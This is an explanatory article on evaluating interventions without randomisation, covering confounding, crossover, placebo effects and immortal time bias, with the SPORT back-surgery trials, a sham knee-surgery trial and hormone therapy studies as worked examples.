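# Study designs for evaluating safety interventions when randomisation is infeasible and treatment arms are unequal

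## What does it mean to say that an intervention works?

An intervention is anything people do to change an outcome, such as an operation, a drug, a speed limit or a filter on an AI system. It works if people fare better with it than they would have without it. The standard test in medicine is the randomised trial, in which investigators assign people by chance to the intervention or the alternative and then compare the two groups, or arms. Often researchers can't run such a trial and have to compare people who got their treatment by choice rather than chance, so the arms may differ in many ways besides the treatment. This is a common problem in comparing surgery with conservative care (treatment without an operation, such as physiotherapy, medication or a cast), because surgeons choose whom to operate on and patients choose whether to accept. AI developers face a similar difficulty in judging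 whether a safety measure reduced harm if they switched it on for every user on the same day.

### One patient, two outcomes

The textbook passage *8.2 Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives for another four years. If her doctors had given her a new kind of surgery instead, she would have died after one year. The causal effect of the surgery on Joyce is the difference between those two outcomes, a loss of three years. Her doctors see only the first outcome, because she did not have the surgery.

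Statisticians call the two outcomes potential outcomes. If Y¹ is a person's outcome with surgery and Y⁰ is the same person's outcome with conservative care, the causal effect on that person is Y¹ − Y⁰. Jerzy Neyman first formalised this model in 1923, according to *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same person, so the effect on that person can't be observed either. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave this problem its usual name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

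Holland describes two ways round it. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between tries. If a room is dark, and I flick the switch and the light comes on, I take it that the room would have stayed dark had I left the switch alone. Engineers do this with laboratory equipment all the time. It won't do for surgery, since nobody can operate on a patient, watch her die, and then start again with physiotherapy. The other way is to stop asking about Joyce and ask about a population. The average causal effect is

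E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰],

the mean outcome if everybody had surgery minus the mean outcome if everybody had conservative care. Different people can supply information about the two means, which is why researchers can hope to estimate it.

A treatment can have no average effect and still kill some people and save others. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, describe a hypothetical family of 20 candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die if all had the transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. In the same example, 13 of the 20 actually receive a heart and seven of those die (54%), while three of the other seven die (43%). The death rate is higher among recipients because the sicker relatives got the hearts, so a simple comparison of the two rates would wrongly suggest that transplants increase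 deaths on average.

So the claim that "surgery works" is incomplete until it specifies an estimand, the exact effect a study tries to estimate, including which people, treatments, outcome and period it covers. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) calls specifying the estimand crucial, because the possible estimands can differ substantially in size, risk of bias and meaning. The period alone can decide the answer. Hernán and Robins imagine two investigators who reach different but correct conclusions from the same trial of antibiotics for plague in elderly people. One compares deaths within a year and finds that the drugs cut mortality by 95%, while the other compares deaths within a hundred years and finds no effect.

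(All of this also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on anyone else's treatment. For a hip operation that seems safe. For a vaccine it is false, since my neighbour's jab protects me too.)

### Fit patients and frail patients

A simple comparison of two arms gives the average causal effect when the arms are exchangeable, meaning that each would have had the other's outcomes had it received the other's treatment. Exchangeability usually fails because of confounding, the distortion that arises when something that influences who is treated also influences the outcome. Confounding can reverse the sign of a result. In another hypothetical case from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, yet people on aspirin die at one and a half times the rate of people off it, because doctors prescribe it to people with heart disease.

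A hypothetical example shows how confounding works and how a simple calculation can adjust for it. A hospital treats 1,000 patients for the same condition, 750 of them fit and 250 frail. Its surgeons prefer to operate on fit patients.

| | Surgery | Conservative care |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among fit patients | 35 of 700 (5%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Deaths among frail patients | 25 of 100 (25%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
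| Deaths among all patients (crude risk) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Risk standardised to all 1,000 patients | 10% | 15% |

The crude risk of death is 7.5% with surgery and 25% without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points. But 87.5% of the surgical patients were fit, compared with 25% of the others, and fit patients die less often with or without surgery. Within each fitness group, the risk is only 5 points lower for surgical patients.

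We can get one figure for the whole hospital by weighting each group's risk under a given treatment by that group's share of all 1,000 patients. Epidemiologists call this standardisation. If everyone had surgery, the risk would be 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%. If everyone had conservative care, it would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, so the gap is now 5 points.

The other 12.5 points are how much the two groups' risks would have differed if nobody had had surgery. *Causal inference*, an online guide for data scientists, splits any crude gap into this difference in prognosis and the effect on those who were treated. If the 800 surgical patients had all had conservative care instead, 70 of the fit and 30 of the frail would have died, a risk of 12.5%. Surgery reduced that to 7.5%, which is the effect. The 200 patients who did have conservative care died at a rate of 25%, and the gap between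 12.5% and 25% is due entirely to differences between the patients. The crude gap implies one life saved for about every six operations, while the standardised figure is one for every 20.

The calculation depends on the assumption that, within both the fit group and the frail group, patients who had surgery were exchangeable with patients who did not. Suppose the surgeons also turned away smokers, and nobody recorded who smoked. Then the fit patients left to conservative care include more smokers, and smoking still accounts for part of the 5-point difference. No test on the recorded data can rule this out. As Hernán and Robins point out, checking the assumption would require the outcomes people would have had under the treatment they did not get, which are unobserved.

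Another requirement is positivity: every kind of person in the study must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. If the surgeons had refused every frail patient, there would be no data on frail patients who had surgery, and weighting could not make up for that. A researcher could still estimate the effect among fit patients, but the result would apply only to them. Igelström and colleagues distinguish this case, where a kind of patient could not have received the treatment, from the milder one where such patients could have received it but, by chance, none in the sample did.

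In the example, surgery lowers the risk by 5 points for both fit and frail patients, so the average effect is the same for any group of them. Real effects are seldom this uniform. If surgery helped the fit by 5 points and did nothing for the frail, the average effect would be 3.75 points over all 1,000 patients, about 4.4 among those who had surgery and 1.25 among those who did not. All three averages are correct, but a hospital considering surgery for the patients it now treats conservatively needs the 1.25-point figure.

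### What randomisation buys

A person has their potential outcomes, like their genes, before anyone assigns a treatment, so a coin toss cannot depend on them. In a large trial, both arms therefore contain about the same mix of fit and frail people, of smokers and non-smokers, and of every trait that nobody recorded. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with research assistants who misread their instructions and treat the wrong group. In a randomised trial the mistake would not matter, because either group would have shown the same risk under the treatment.

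Random assignment makes the arms exchangeable on average over many hypothetical repetitions, or "at least under repeated sampling", as *Threshold‐crossing* puts it. In any single trial, especially a small one, most of the frail patients may end up in one arm by chance.

Randomisation also governs only the initial assignment. People may later drop out or switch treatments. Dropping out can create selection bias, the distortion caused by which people enter or remain in the analysis, even in a randomised trial. (Statisticians and economists often also use the term for any non-random choice of treatment, but that is confounding and needs different remedies.) Hernán and Robins give the example of an HIV drug study in which both side effects and severe disease make patients drop out. Treated patients who stayed despite side effects probably did not also have severe disease. The remaining treated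 patients are therefore healthier than the remaining untreated ones, and a useless drug appears to save lives.

Another problem is crossover, when patients switch from their assigned treatment to the other one. Researchers can ignore the switching and compare everyone as assigned. This estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not one receives it. It keeps randomisation's protection against confounding as long as no outcomes are missing, but it can be far smaller than the effect of the operation. If surgery lowers the risk by 5 percentage points for everyone, but 40% of the surgery arm decline it and 30% of the conservative arm get it anyway, the difference between the arms shrinks to 1.5 points. The alternative is to estimate the per-protocol effect, which is the effect of following a stated treatment strategy as specified. This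 reintroduces confounding, since patients who abandon physiotherapy for an operation are unlikely to have been doing well on it. Igelström and colleagues therefore say that the assumptions behind observational studies also apply to trials with imperfect adherence when the aim is to estimate anything other than the intention-to-treat effect.

### Why nobody randomised

Sometimes it would be wrong to randomise. Donor hearts are scarce, and most people think they should go to the patients likely to gain most from them. Hernán and Robins doubt that an ethics committee would let investigators assign them at random.

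Patients may also refuse randomisation, or agree to it and then not follow their assigned treatment, as many did in SPORT, a group of American studies of spinal surgery. People have strong preferences about whether to have surgery or wait, and they will always know which they had.

Trials can't reliably detect rare harms because too few cases occur. If a treatment raises the risk of a serious harm from one in a million to three in a million, a trial with a million people in each arm should expect one case against three, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies using the target trial framework*, also list long-term safety among the questions that trials often cannot feasibly answer. They mention urgency too. A trial may take years, and some decisions have to be made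 before it finishes.

Some changes, such as a new law or a hospital-wide rule, reach everyone at once. After that, there are no untreated people to compare with, so positivity fails for the whole population. The only comparisons left are with the past or with another place where the change did not happen.

### Four ways for arms to be unequal

People who object that two arms "weren't equal" may mean any of four things, and the damage differs in each case.

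The arms may differ in size, which is the most visible inequality and the least harmful. A trial that randomly assigns far more people to one arm still produces exchangeable arms, but a small arm makes the estimate less precise. In the hospital example, the estimate of how all 750 fit patients would fare under conservative care is based on five deaths among 50 patients. Two more deaths among those 50 would have widened the standardised gap from 5 points to 8, and two fewer would have narrowed it to 2.

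Treatments with the same label may differ in content, because "surgery" and "conservative care" each cover several things.

When versions of a treatment differ in their effects, a study's result is an average over whatever mixture of versions it happened to contain. Conservative care, for example, can mean a supervised exercise programme for one patient and painkillers for another. Hernán and Robins describe two imaginary trials with the same protocol and the same kind of patients. In one, experienced surgeons take the high-risk cases and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients go to whichever surgeon is free, and many high-risk patients die after being operated on by inexperienced surgeons. Both trials are sound, but they measured the effects of different treatments.

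The treatments being compared may start at different times. Conservative care can begin on the day of diagnosis, while an operation has a waiting list. Hansford and colleagues give the example of elderly people with lung cancer, some of whom have surgery within six months. If researchers count from diagnosis and group patients by whether they eventually had surgery, everyone in the surgery arm has by definition survived until the operation, and anyone who died while waiting is counted in the arm without surgery. This counts survival before the operation as a benefit of the operation. Researchers can avoid this by writing down the randomised trial they would have run, then imitating it with the data they have, an approach known as target trial emulation.

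Lastly, follow-up or measurement may differ between arms. Hansford and colleagues cite a study that compared replacing one knee with replacing both in stages, and included only patients who returned data 12 months after surgery. If patients were more willing to reply after one operation than the other, and persistent pain affected both whether they replied and how well they could move, the result is biased. Even if every patient replies, one arm can be checked more closely for complications. A surgeon who sees patients at six weeks, three months and a year will find complications that a physiotherapist who discharges patients after their last session never hears about.

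## What goes wrong when patients choose between surgery and conservative care?

Patients who choose surgery differ from those who don't in how ill they are, how fast they are getting worse and what they expect the operation to do for them. The Spine Patient Outcomes Research Trial (SPORT) shows how these differences affect a comparison. Its investigators ran a randomised trial and, alongside it, followed people who refused randomisation and chose their own treatment. Both groups came from the same 13 spine clinics in 11 American states, met the same entry criteria and filled in the same questionnaires.

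SPORT covered three back conditions, and its largest study was of herniated discs. A herniated disc is a cushion between two vertebrae that has bulged or burst and presses on a nerve, usually causing pain down the leg. Every patient was a candidate for surgery, with symptoms that had lasted at least six weeks and a herniation confirmed by a scan. The operation, called a discectomy, removes the piece of disc pressing on the nerve. Conservative care was whatever the clinic usually gave, and the protocol recommended at least physiotherapy, advice on home exercises and anti-inflammatory drugs.

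The main outcomes were questionnaire scores. The SF-36, a general health survey, has scales for bodily pain and physical function that run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better. The Oswestry Disability Index also runs from 0 to 100, but a higher score means more disability. The investigators considered about 10 points on any of these scales the smallest difference that matters to patients.

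Of 1,991 eligible patients, 501 agreed to be randomised. Another 743 declined randomisation but let the investigators follow them, and the rest did not take part.

### Who chose the operation

Weinstein, Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Surgical vs Nonoperative Treatment for Lumbar Disk Herniation*, followed the 743 patients who declined randomisation. Of these, 719 had at least one follow-up visit. Within two years, 528 of them had surgery and 191 did not. This imbalance reduces precision somewhat but does not by itself cause bias. The differences between the two groups at enrolment are more worrying.

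| At enrolment | Had surgery (528) | Did not (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily pain score (higher is better) | 21.2 | 36.2 |
| Physical function score (higher is better) | 30.8 | 52.5 |
| Oswestry disability score (lower is better) | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Thought the problem was getting worse | 52% | 20% |
| Thought the problem was getting better | 6% | 30% |
| Very dissatisfied with their symptoms | 89% | 59% |

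The surgical patients were also three years younger on average, had fewer joint problems, and were more likely to be claiming disability compensation or to have weakness or numbness from the trapped nerve.

People had surgery because their pain was severe and getting worse. But the severity of pain and whether it is getting worse also predict a patient's score a year later, with or without an operation. This is confounding by indication, which arises when the reason for giving a treatment also predicts the outcome. It is hard to avoid in surgery because a good surgeon considers the patient's condition when deciding whether to operate.

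The direction of the bias isn't obvious. In the hospital example earlier, the surgeons preferred fit patients, which made surgery look better than it was. In SPORT, the patients in the worst condition had the surgery, but surgery again looked better than it was, because the investigators measured each patient's improvement since enrolment. People tend to sign up for an operation when their symptoms are unusually bad, and they tend to be doing better at the next assessment whether or not they had treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

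At one year, before any adjustment, the surgical patients had improved by 15.3 points more than the others on pain. But they had started 15.0 points lower, so on these figures the two groups ended the year with roughly the same pain. A researcher who compared final scores would conclude that surgery had almost no effect, while one who compared improvements would conclude that it improved pain scores by about 15 points. The first would be right only if the whole initial gap would have closed without surgery, and the second only if none of it would have.

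Weinstein and colleagues used regression to estimate something in between. In effect, they compared surgical patients with conservatively treated patients who had the same starting scores and were similar in many other recorded traits, including age, work, compensation claims, smoking, the type and position of the herniation, and whether they thought they were getting worse. The adjustment cut the one-year difference from 15.3 points to 10.8 on pain, and from 25.1 to 15.0 on physical function.

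The middle column of the next table shows the adjusted results, and the right-hand column shows the results for patients who accepted randomisation. Positive numbers favour surgery on every measure. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could plausibly have moved each estimate.

| Extra improvement with surgery | Patients who chose, adjusted | Randomised patients, compared as assigned |
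|---|---|---|
| Bodily pain, 3 months | 14.8 (10.8 to 18.9) | 2.9 (−2.2 to 8.0) |
| Bodily pain, 2 years | 10.2 (5.9 to 14.5) | 3.2 (−2.0 to 8.4) |
| Physical function, 3 months | 15.4 (11.6 to 19.2) | 2.8 (−2.5 to 8.1) |
| Physical function, 2 years | 12.0 (7.9 to 16.1) | 0 (−5.4 to 5.5) |
| Disability, 3 months | 15.2 (11.8 to 18.5) | 4.7 (0.2 to 9.3) |
| Disability, 2 years | 13.4 (9.7 to 17.0) | 2.7 (−1.9 to 7.4) |

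Surgery has a clear advantage among patients who chose their treatment, though it shrinks a little over two years, and only a small advantage among randomised patients. In the randomised group, one confidence interval, for disability at three months, just excludes zero, but when the investigators tested all the time points together, they found no significant difference on any of the three measures.

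A large share of the randomised patients did not get the treatment they were assigned, so the randomised results alone do not show that confounding produced the whole benefit in the middle column.

### The randomised patients chose too

Weinstein, Tosteson and colleagues (2006) reported on the randomised patients in a companion paper with the same main title, *Surgical vs Nonoperative Treatment for Lumbar Disk Herniation*. Within three months, only 50% of those assigned to surgery had had it, but so had 30% of those assigned to conservative care. By two years, the investigators were comparing a group in which 140 of 232 patients (60%) had had surgery with one in which 107 of 240 (45%) had.

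The right-hand column is an intention-to-treat analysis, so crossover pulls its result towards zero. If surgery improves everyone's score by the same amount, then

difference between arms = (share operated on in the surgery arm − share operated on in the conservative arm) × benefit of surgery.

When 60% of the patients assigned to surgery have it, and 45% of those assigned to conservative care do too, a 10-point benefit from surgery shrinks to a difference of about 1.6 points between the groups. A 40-point benefit, which would be astonishing, shrinks to about 6.3. The trial's interval for pain at two years, −2.0 to 8.4, includes both of these differences and zero. The intention-to-treat result is therefore a fair estimate of what happens when a clinic assigns people to surgery and then lets them choose, but we learn very little from it about what the operation does.

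Enrolling more patients would have helped only if the trial had been impractically large. The investigators had planned for 250 patients in each arm, enough to detect a 10-point difference, and did not allow for crossover. The required sample size rises with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so detecting 1.6 points instead of 10 takes about 40 times as many patients, or some 20,000 in total.

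One remedy is to regroup the patients by the treatment they actually had, which is called an as-treated analysis. Weinstein and colleagues had planned one in advance as a check. In that analysis, the estimated benefit of surgery at one year was 15.0 points on pain (10.9 to 19.2) and 17.5 on physical function (13.6 to 21.5), compared with 2.8 and 1.2 in the intention-to-treat analysis of the same patients.

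But regrouping patients by the treatment they received loses the balance that randomisation created. The randomised arms had similar average disability scores at the start, 47.5 and 46.3. In both arms, patients who went on to have surgery had started with an average score of about 52, while those who avoided it had started at about 41. An as-treated analysis therefore compares groups that already differed before treatment. It needs the same kind of adjustment as the study of people who had refused randomisation, and carries the same risk of missing a relevant difference between the groups.

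Adjusting for starting scores can't fully correct this, because many patients changed treatment in response to what happened after they enrolled. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of both papers, most patients who skipped their assigned surgery had improved considerably before it could take place, and most who crossed over to surgery did so because they were getting worse. An as-treated analysis counts the early improvers as successes of conservative care, which makes conservative care look better than it is. The patients who got worse can distort the result in the other direction, and nobody knows which error is larger. If investigators measure these patients' progress from the last visit before the operation, which is often a low point, they attribute to surgery any rebound that would have happened anyway.

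(In the group who had refused randomisation, Weinstein and colleagues tried measuring from enrolment instead, and the one-year results were similar. But 91% of the patients there who chose surgery had it within six weeks, so there was little time for anyone to get worse while waiting.)

### Two more conditions

The same thing happened in SPORT's study of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that squeezes the nerves and often makes walking painful. In the study, 289 patients accepted randomisation and 365 chose their own treatment. By two years, 67% of the patients assigned to surgery had undergone it, as had 43% of those assigned to conservative care.

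Patients' preferences drove much of this. Before they knew their assignment, 22 of the patients assigned to conservative care had said they definitely wanted surgery, and 17 of them had it. All 11 patients who definitely wanted surgery and were assigned to it had the operation.

This time the intention-to-treat analysis found a benefit at two years on pain, of 7.8 points (1.5 to 14.1), but not on physical function, where the difference was 0.1 points (−6.4 to 6.5). The as-treated estimates for the same patients were 11.7 and 8.1. Because 67% of patients assigned to surgery and 43% of those assigned to conservative care had operations, the intention-to-treat comparison should show only about a quarter of any benefit. If the as-treated estimates are right, it should therefore show differences of about 2.8 and 1.9. The observed difference was larger than expected for pain and smaller for function,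 but both expected values fall within the intervals. Heavy crossover leaves the result so imprecise that surgery can appear to help on one scale but not another when the underlying benefits are similar.

SPORT's remaining condition was degenerative spondylolisthesis, in which one vertebra slips forward over the next. *Surgical versus nonsurgical treatment for lumbar degenerative spondylolisthesis* (2007) reports that about 40% of randomised patients had crossed over in each direction by one year. The intention-to-treat analysis found no significant effect on the main outcomes. The as-treated analysis, which pooled the randomised patients with those who had chosen their treatment, found a benefit of 18.1 points on pain at two years (14.5 to 21.7). All three studies thus found a small or uncertain effect when they compared patients by assigned treatment, and a large one when they compared them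 by treatment received. This repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation for the large effects, but it does not help rule out confounding, because patients in all three studies had the same reasons for choosing surgery.

### An operation is more than the cutting

Even if the adjustment had perfectly matched surgical and conservative patients on their disc problem, pain and outlook, their treatment would still differ in much more than the removal of a piece of disc. An operation comes with a date to look forward to, a surgeon who can explain what was wrong and that it is now fixed, a period of rest, and appointments afterwards. In SPORT, patients who had their operation more than six weeks after enrolling also had extra study visits six weeks and three months after surgery.

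Conservative care was often more of what patients had already tried. They could enter the trial only if their symptoms had persisted through at least six weeks of treatment without surgery. Among those who refused randomisation, 73% had received physiotherapy before enrolling, and only 43% received it during the study, although the protocol recommended it. Weinstein and colleagues acknowledge that if some of the conservative treatments were ineffective or inappropriate, the study may overestimate the benefit of surgery. They also point out that patients in conservative care did well, improving by 32 points on pain in a year, compared with 20 in an earlier study in Maine.

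Patients know which treatment they have had. Someone who has just had an operation has good reason to expect to feel better, while someone continuing with exercises that haven't worked may not. This expectation can improve questionnaire scores by reducing pain, which is a placebo effect, or by leading patients to rate the same pain as milder.

Whether a placebo effect counts as bias depends on the estimand. Relief that comes from expectation is part of the effect if the question is whether people feel better for having had an operation, but it is a source of bias if the question is whether removing the disc fragment helps. That bias matters because a patient could in principle have had the same relief without the risks of a discectomy. If patients report improvement when their pain hasn't changed, their answers bias the estimate for either question.

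Adjustment cannot separate the effect of the cutting from the effect of patients' expectations, because everyone in the surgery arm had both. To separate them, investigators have to give some patients an operation with the crucial step left out. A Finnish team did this in FIDELITY, a trial of partial meniscectomy. In this procedure, one of the most common orthopaedic operations in the world, a surgeon trims worn and torn cartilage in the knee.

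Sensible Medicine's *Bravery (and Humility) is Needed to do Proper Medical Science* describes a trial that compared knee surgery with a placebo operation. The patients were about 52 years old and had no significant arthritis. They were randomly assigned to the real operation or the placebo only after the surgeon had looked inside the knee with a camera. For the placebo, the surgeon asked for all the usual instruments, moved the knee about, pressed a mechanical shaver with no blade against the outside of the kneecap, and ran the suction. The patient stayed in the operating room for as long as a real operation would have taken. Afterwards, patients could not tell which procedure they had received.

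The arms did not differ significantly on any of the three main outcome scores. The investigators first reported results in 2013 and published a ten-year follow-up in 2026.

| Ten years later | Real operation | Placebo operation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 75% | 84% |
| Arthritis had progressed | 81% | 70% |
| Knee replacement or realignment of the shin bone | 12% | 4% |

The difference in arthritis narrowly missed statistical significance. *This Common Knee Surgery May Be Doing More Harm Than Good* (SciTechDaily, 2026), the University of Helsinki's account, reports that the real operation left people with more symptoms and poorer function than the placebo. The lead investigator, Teppo Järvinen, suggests that the operation may be harmful. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that trimming the cartilage doesn't help.

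In SPORT, three quarters of the patients whose cartilage had been trimmed were satisfied a decade later, but satisfaction was even more common among patients whose surgeon had trimmed nothing. A surgeon who followed only the first group might reasonably have taken its satisfaction as proof that the operation worked. Some of the satisfaction in the trial may have come from patients' expectations and some from knees that improved on their own, but there was no untreated arm to distinguish the two.

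This doesn't show that discectomy is a placebo. A disc fragment pressing on a nerve is a different problem from worn cartilage, and surgeons can explain more directly why removing the fragment should relieve leg pain, although they also had a plausible explanation for why the knee operation should work.

### Did SPORT show that surgery works?

In *Surgical Versus Nonoperative Treatment for Lumbar Disc Herniation*, the SPORT investigators Weinstein, Lurie and colleagues (2008) pooled the randomised disc patients with those who had chosen their treatment, and compared them by treatment received. After four years, surgical patients were still ahead by 15.0 points on pain (11.8 to 18.1). The investigators conclude that surgery relieved symptoms and improved function more than nonoperative treatment, and that the intention-to-treat analysis underestimates the effect of surgery.

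They argue that the two groups of patients were very similar at enrolment and that the as-treated effects did not differ significantly between them. They also cite another randomised trial, by Peul and colleagues, in which 39% of the patients assigned to conservative care crossed over to surgery within about five months, and the difference between the arms was again small after a year.

The agreement between the two groups is good evidence that people who accept randomisation respond much like people who refuse it. It is less reassuring about the main worry, which was that people who have surgery differ from people who don't. In both groups the patients in more pain were the ones who had surgery, so the two analyses share a source of bias and can be expected to agree.

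A better argument for the investigators' reading is that the as-treated and intention-to-treat results are consistent with each other. At one year, 57% of the patients assigned to surgery and 41% of those assigned to conservative care had had an operation. If surgery improved pain scores by 15.0 points, that 16-percentage-point gap should have produced a difference of 2.4 points between the arms. The trial found a difference of 2.8, which is close, but its confidence interval of −2.3 to 7.8 also includes no effect.

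Confounding would also have to be severe to explain the whole benefit of surgery. Among patients who chose their treatment, adjusting for all the recorded traits reduced the one-year difference in pain by 4.5 points, to 10.8. To explain the rest, unrecorded traits would have to account for more than twice as much of the difference as all the recorded ones combined. That is possible, but the recorded traits already included the most obvious confounders, such as how much pain patients were in and whether it was getting worse. One notable omission was how much patients wanted surgery. The four-year analysis adjusted for this too, and the benefit remained, even though 70% of the patients who had surgery had wanted it beforehand, compared with 11% of those who did not.

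Patients' expectations are a more serious problem than confounding. Weinstein and colleagues wrote in 2006 that, without a sham operation for comparison, some of the improvement with surgery may have been a placebo effect. Patients rated every main outcome in SPORT themselves, and all of them knew which treatment they had received. According to NEJM Clinician, an editorial published with the two 2006 papers argued that a trial with a sham-surgery arm would therefore be ethically justified.

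The outcomes that depend least on a patient's opinion were also the least favourable to surgery. Among disc patients who chose their own treatment, 71.5% of those who had surgery were satisfied with their symptoms after two years, compared with 49.1% of those who had conservative care, after adjustment. The figures for having a job were 89.1% and 86.5%, a difference of 2.5 points (−4.1 to 9.1). Patients' expectations would produce a pattern like this, since they affect reported satisfaction more easily than employment. So would a real reduction in pain that had little effect on whether people worked, and most were already working before treatment.

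Even a benefit that lasts four years could be a placebo effect. In FIDELITY, the patients who had the placebo operation were still satisfied after ten years.

Based on SPORT, patients with a herniated disc who choose surgery probably feel better, and sooner, than similar patients who don't. This is useful to someone deciding whether to have the operation. But a surgeon or an insurer may need to know whether removing the disc fragment causes the difference, and SPORT provides much weaker evidence for that.

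SUcceSS, a placebo-controlled trial of back surgery for spinal stenosis, is under way in Australia. In the placebo operation, the surgeon makes the same incision and parts the same muscles but removes no bone. The trial enrolled its first patient in January 2019, and its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, ANZCTR's *SUcceSS* (2017), lists 71 recruits out of a planned 160. The registry entry puts the last data collection at the end of 2028, but the George Institute's project page, *SUcceSS*, gives 2027 as the expected completion year.

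Perhaps because recruitment is so slow, the SUcceSS investigators also plan to use data from patients who declined randomisation. These data will provide a starting estimate of the effect, which the randomised results will revise. The method is designed to give the starting estimate less weight if the two disagree. Including these patients should make the final estimate more precise, but they know whether they had a real operation, so the starting estimate may include the expectation effect that the placebo arm is meant to remove.

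## When does follow-up begin for each group?

Patients usually wait for surgery, and researchers have to decide how to count what happens during the wait. This hardly mattered for the patients with herniated discs who chose surgery in SPORT, since most had it within weeks and the condition is not fatal. But some people with cancer die while waiting, and counting those deaths carelessly can make an ineffective operation appear to save lives.

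Suppose 1,000 people learn that they have cancer, and a hospital picks half of them at random and books them for an operation three months later. The operation does nothing. In each half, 10% die in the first three months and another 10% over the rest of the year, so the true one-year risk of death is 20% with or without surgery. Of the 500 booked patients, 50 die before their date and 450 have the operation.

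A researcher who later opens the hospital's records can see who had the operation, but not who had a booking.

| | Had the operation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 450 | 550 |
| Deaths within a year | 50 | 150 |
| Risk of death | 11% | 27% |

The operation now seems to lower the risk of death by 16 percentage points. Adjusting for age or fitness would not help, because the hospital booked patients at random. The whole gap comes from the 50 people who died waiting, whom the researcher has counted in the wrong arm.

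For the 450 surgical patients, the first three months are immortal time. This is follow-up time during which a person cannot have the outcome because of how the researcher defined the groups. Anyone who died in those months went into the other group. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) report in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* that Gail described the problem in heart transplant studies in 1972.

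If follow-up starts at the operation for surgical patients and at diagnosis for everyone else, the comparison is still biased, because the surgical patients have already survived the three months in which people die fastest. *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time* (2024) argues that the name "immortal time bias" is misleading, because selecting or misclassifying patients causes both the bias and the immortal time.

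The error can be much larger than 16 points. In *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups*, Pilleron, Maringe and colleagues (2023) simulated cancer patients for whom surgery had no effect, then grouped them by whether they eventually had it. This produced false gains in one-year survival of 9 to 32 points. The bias grew when patients died sooner or waited longer for surgery.

### Describing the trial first

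A randomised trial avoids this problem because a patient becomes eligible, gets an assignment and starts follow-up at the same moment, known as time zero. If someone assigned to surgery dies on the waiting list, the death counts as a death in the surgery group. In target trial emulation, researchers use existing data to imitate a trial and try to make these three events coincide.

Maringe, Benitez Majano and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reflections on modern methods* for lung cancer surgery in older people, who seldom take part in trials. They used English cancer registry data linked to hospital records. The table describes the trial they wanted to imitate and how they imitated it.

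| Component | Trial they would have run | Imitation with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 70 to 89, early-stage (I or II) non-small cell lung cancer, reasonably fit, few other illnesses | The same criteria, applied at diagnosis |
| Strategies | Surgery within six months, or no surgery in that time | The same, using the dates of operations |
| Assignment | At random | A copy of every patient in each arm |
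| Time zero | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Follow-up | One year, or until death | The same |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | The same |
| Causal contrast | Difference in one-year survival if everyone followed their strategy | The same |
| Analysis | Compare survival in the two arms | The same, with weights for patients who depart from their strategy |

The six months allowed for surgery are called a grace period. Without one, a study would have to compare people who had surgery on the day of diagnosis with everybody else, and few people have surgery that quickly. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a database in which five people start aspirin at time zero and 5,000 more start within three months. A comparison based on the five would have too few aspirin users to be useful, and it would put the 5,000 in the group without aspirin.

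Maringe and colleagues used the per-protocol effect as the causal contrast. They could not estimate the effect of assigning someone to surgery, which a randomised trial could estimate, because the records do not show which treatment doctors had planned. A patient who died in the second month might have had a date for surgery or might never have been a candidate.

### Hormone therapy and the women who had already started

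Follow-up can also start too late. If a study enrols people who have been taking a drug for years, it leaves out everyone the drug harmed early on. Epidemiologists call people who are already taking the drug prevalent users.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 women, half start a drug. In each half, 100 women are at risk of a heart attack and the other 900 never have one. Without the drug, an at-risk woman has a 10% chance of a first heart attack each year. The drug raises this to 50% in the first year and has no effect after that.

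| | Started the drug | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in year 1 | 50 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| First heart attacks in year 2 | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 9 of 990 (0.9%) |

Over two years, the drug causes 36 extra heart attacks. But a study that starts at the beginning of the second year and enrols only women who have not yet had a heart attack will find that users' risk is about 40% lower than non-users'. This happens because half of the women whom the drug could harm are no longer eligible by then, while nine in ten of the equally prone non-users still are.

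Something like this seems to have happened with hormone therapy for the menopause. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 pooled analysis of observational studies found that women using oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of non-users (0.53 to 0.84). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which randomised more than 16,000 women to the same kind of therapy or a placebo, reported that heart disease occurred at 1.29 times the rate in the therapy arm as in the placebo arm (hazard ratio 1.29, 1.02 to 1.63).

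Most of the apparent benefit of hormone therapy disappeared when researchers analysed existing data with a different design. Confounding had been an obvious possible explanation for the benefit, since women who take hormones may be healthier in ways that nobody recorded. One of the favourable observational results came from the Nurses' Health Study, where researchers compared current users with non-users. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the same study as a series of trials, each comparing women who were just starting the therapy with eligible women who were not.

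The hazard ratio was 1.42 over the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). Hansford and colleagues describe this as an increased risk similar to the trial's, but only the two-year estimate fits that description, and its interval includes 1. The reanalysis is stronger evidence that the protective effect was an artefact than that the therapy is harmful.

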